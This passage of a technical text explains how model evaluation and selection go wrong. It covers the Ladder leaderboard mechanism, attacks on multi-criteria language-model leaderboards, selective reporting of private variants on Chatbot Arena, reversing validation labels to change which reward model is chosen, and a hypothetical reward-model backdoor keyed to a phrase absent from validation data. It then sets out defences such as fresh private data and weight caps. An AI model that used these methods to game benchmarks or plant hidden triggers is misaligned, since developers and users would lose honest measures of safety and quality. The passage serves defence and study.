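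A second version of the Ladder sets the step from the data, so the new blend has to improve by more than $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between its losses and those of the previous best. If two blends disagree on 6% of 1,000 pairs, the new one needs a net gain of at least eight pairs. This test is lenient, because a result that good would occur by luck about 15% of the time, but it was enough in Blum and Hardt's attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 labels. The ordinary leaderboard badly overstated the final submission's performance, while the Ladder's error was no larger than one would expect from the luckiest of the random submissions.

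On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, the Ladder's ranking was almost the same as the ordinary one. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest. Blum and Hardt suggest this is because people who respond only to clear improvements are in effect already following the Ladder.

Neither method can supply the labels for fitting weights, because logistic regression needs the label of every pair and both methods are designed to hide those labels. The developer still has to fit the weights on data with visible labels. Sharing results also weakens the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that if a participant holds several accounts, the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Teams in one company that pool their results create much the same problem.

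The protection also depends on ranking models by a single measure. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) considers leaderboards with several criteria, where users may ask for the best model under any weighting of them. Many more submissions can then be a new best under some weighting, and each new best reveals something about the test set. For a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions $k$. If the number of criteria also grows, even as slowly as $\log k$, the test set needs to grow with $\sqrt{k}$.

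Allouah and Duchi attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria. They submitted random rules for sending each prompt to one of two models, then combined those rules by a vote. When the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score, the final submission falsely came first in 49% of trials on average. This rose to 95% when the leaderboard revealed the full results of every submission that no earlier one beat on all tasks. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this happens in ordinary development, but a team that tunes a set of safety classifiers while watching the catch rate for a dozen kinds of harm gets the more detailed kind of feedback.

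### Components and labels chosen to win weight

Deliberate manipulation can be as simple as reporting only the best result. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users compare the answers of two anonymous language models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the leaderboard let a small group of providers, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test many variants privately and submit only their preferred variant's score. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, and a lead of that size corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons. Some of that gain presumably reflects real differences between variants, because luck alone would produce it only if each variant had received about 30 votes. But the researchers also entered several variants on the real leaderboard and found that choosing the best score helps even when the models are identical.

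Reward models in a pool may already have been selected on the validation set. If ten suppliers each test 20 variants on a public validation set of 1,000 pairs and submit their best, the developer sees only ten models but is in effect choosing among 200. If all 200 are equally good, the winner's validation score will overstate its true performance by an expected 3.1 points, compared with 1.7 if there had been only ten candidates.

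When two components are close, an attacker can change which one is selected by reversing a few validation labels. In the earlier example, components A and B rank 860 and 850 of 1,000 validation pairs correctly. Reversing six labels on pairs that A gets right and B gets wrong changes the totals to 854 and 856, so B is selected instead. The log-odds weights change little, with A's falling from 1.82 to 1.77 and B's rising from 1.73 to 1.78. The switch lowers accuracy by only one point because B is nearly as good as A. To get a component that ranks 750 pairs correctly selected over A, the attacker would have to reverse 56 labels, and the switch would lower accuracy by 11 points.

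A flaw planted in a reward model on purpose is harder to catch than an accidental one. Someone could train the model to give a bonus, like the one for a flattering last line, to responses containing a phrase that appears in no validation pair, so validation would not reveal it. No published study seems to have tested this attack on a pool of reward models.

MLCommons, an industry association that runs AI benchmarks, tried to prevent a related kind of gaming by keeping its combination secret. Its AILuminate benchmark tests how chatbots respond to hazardous prompts in 12 categories. Several language models, some fine-tuned for the task and others only prompted, judge each response, and a rule combines their verdicts (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). MLCommons chose the rule mainly because it missed few violations and gave repeatable results. It did not disclose the models,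 the fine-tuning data or the rule. A developer who had all three could use the same combination to filter a chatbot's answers and get a perfect score for a chatbot that is not perfectly safe.

The secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the combination beats its best member or whether its members share errors. It is also incomplete, because the same report names many of the models that MLCommons considered. An attack like Blum and Hardt's needs only the scores, not the rule that produced them. Publishing one of five grades instead of an exact score makes such an attack harder, much as rounding does in the Ladder, although a chatbot also receives a grade for each of the 12 categories, which gives an attacker more information than the overall grade alone.

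### Which defences help

Fresh private data are the most dependable defence against leaks. After the components are finished, the developer writes or collects new prompts, has people label the responses, and publishes neither the prompts nor the labels. Even a small new set can show that a component has memorised the old one. The third component in the first example would fall from 86.8% on 1,000 validation pairs to about 78% on new ones, a drop of more than three standard errors with only 300 new pairs. The components without leaked data should be tested on the same new pairs, because a similar drop for all of them would mean only that the new pairs are harder.

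Validation data can be unrepresentative even when they are kept hidden. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects that are popular on a leaderboard, even if its prompts change constantly. Using prompts from the developer's own users avoids some of this problem.

Overlap checks are easy to run but miss a lot of leakage. *Tmax* (2026), a paper on training software agents, describes a common version that flags a training example if any 13 consecutive tokens also appear in the test data. It found no matches in its own dataset. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that such checks do not detect paraphrases. According to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), fragments of solutions, discussions of a question and synthetic data can also point a model to the answer, even after every exact copy has been removed. The checks also require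 access to the training data, which many suppliers of reward models do not publish.

Capping the weights limits any one component's influence on the blend. If no weight may exceed 40% of the total, the component that had memorised 90% of the validation set can no longer outvote the two that had not, and the blend's accuracy returns from 78% to 92%. The cap lowers accuracy when one component is far better than the rest. With independent votes from one component that is right 95% of the time and two that are right 70% of the time, the best rule is to follow the first, which gives 95% accuracy. The cap forces a majority vote, which gives 89%. For blends of scores, the developer needs to cap the scores as well.

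Leave-one-source-out tests help to locate a leak. Random folds cannot do this for components that are already trained, because every fold contains a similar share of the memorised pairs. Suppose instead that the 1,000 validation pairs come from five sources of 200, and the third component memorised two sources completely. It is right on 100% of the pairs from those two and 78% of the pairs from the other three, and its weight falls from 1.88 to 1.27 when the developer leaves both memorised sources out of the fit. The same pattern could appear if the component were really better at that kind of pair, so the next step is to label some new pairs of the same kind. Leaving out one source at a time also shows how well a blend performs on unfamiliar data, which matters even if nothing has leaked.

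As a last defence, the developer can hold back a final test set and use it once, after fixing the pool, the rule and the weights. With 1,000 pairs, it measures an accuracy of 85% to within about 2.2 points. Earlier overuse of the validation data doesn't bias this estimate, provided that no component was trained or tuned on the test set and nobody has tampered with its labels. If the developer changes the weights because the result is disappointing, the test set becomes validation data, and the next version needs a new test set.
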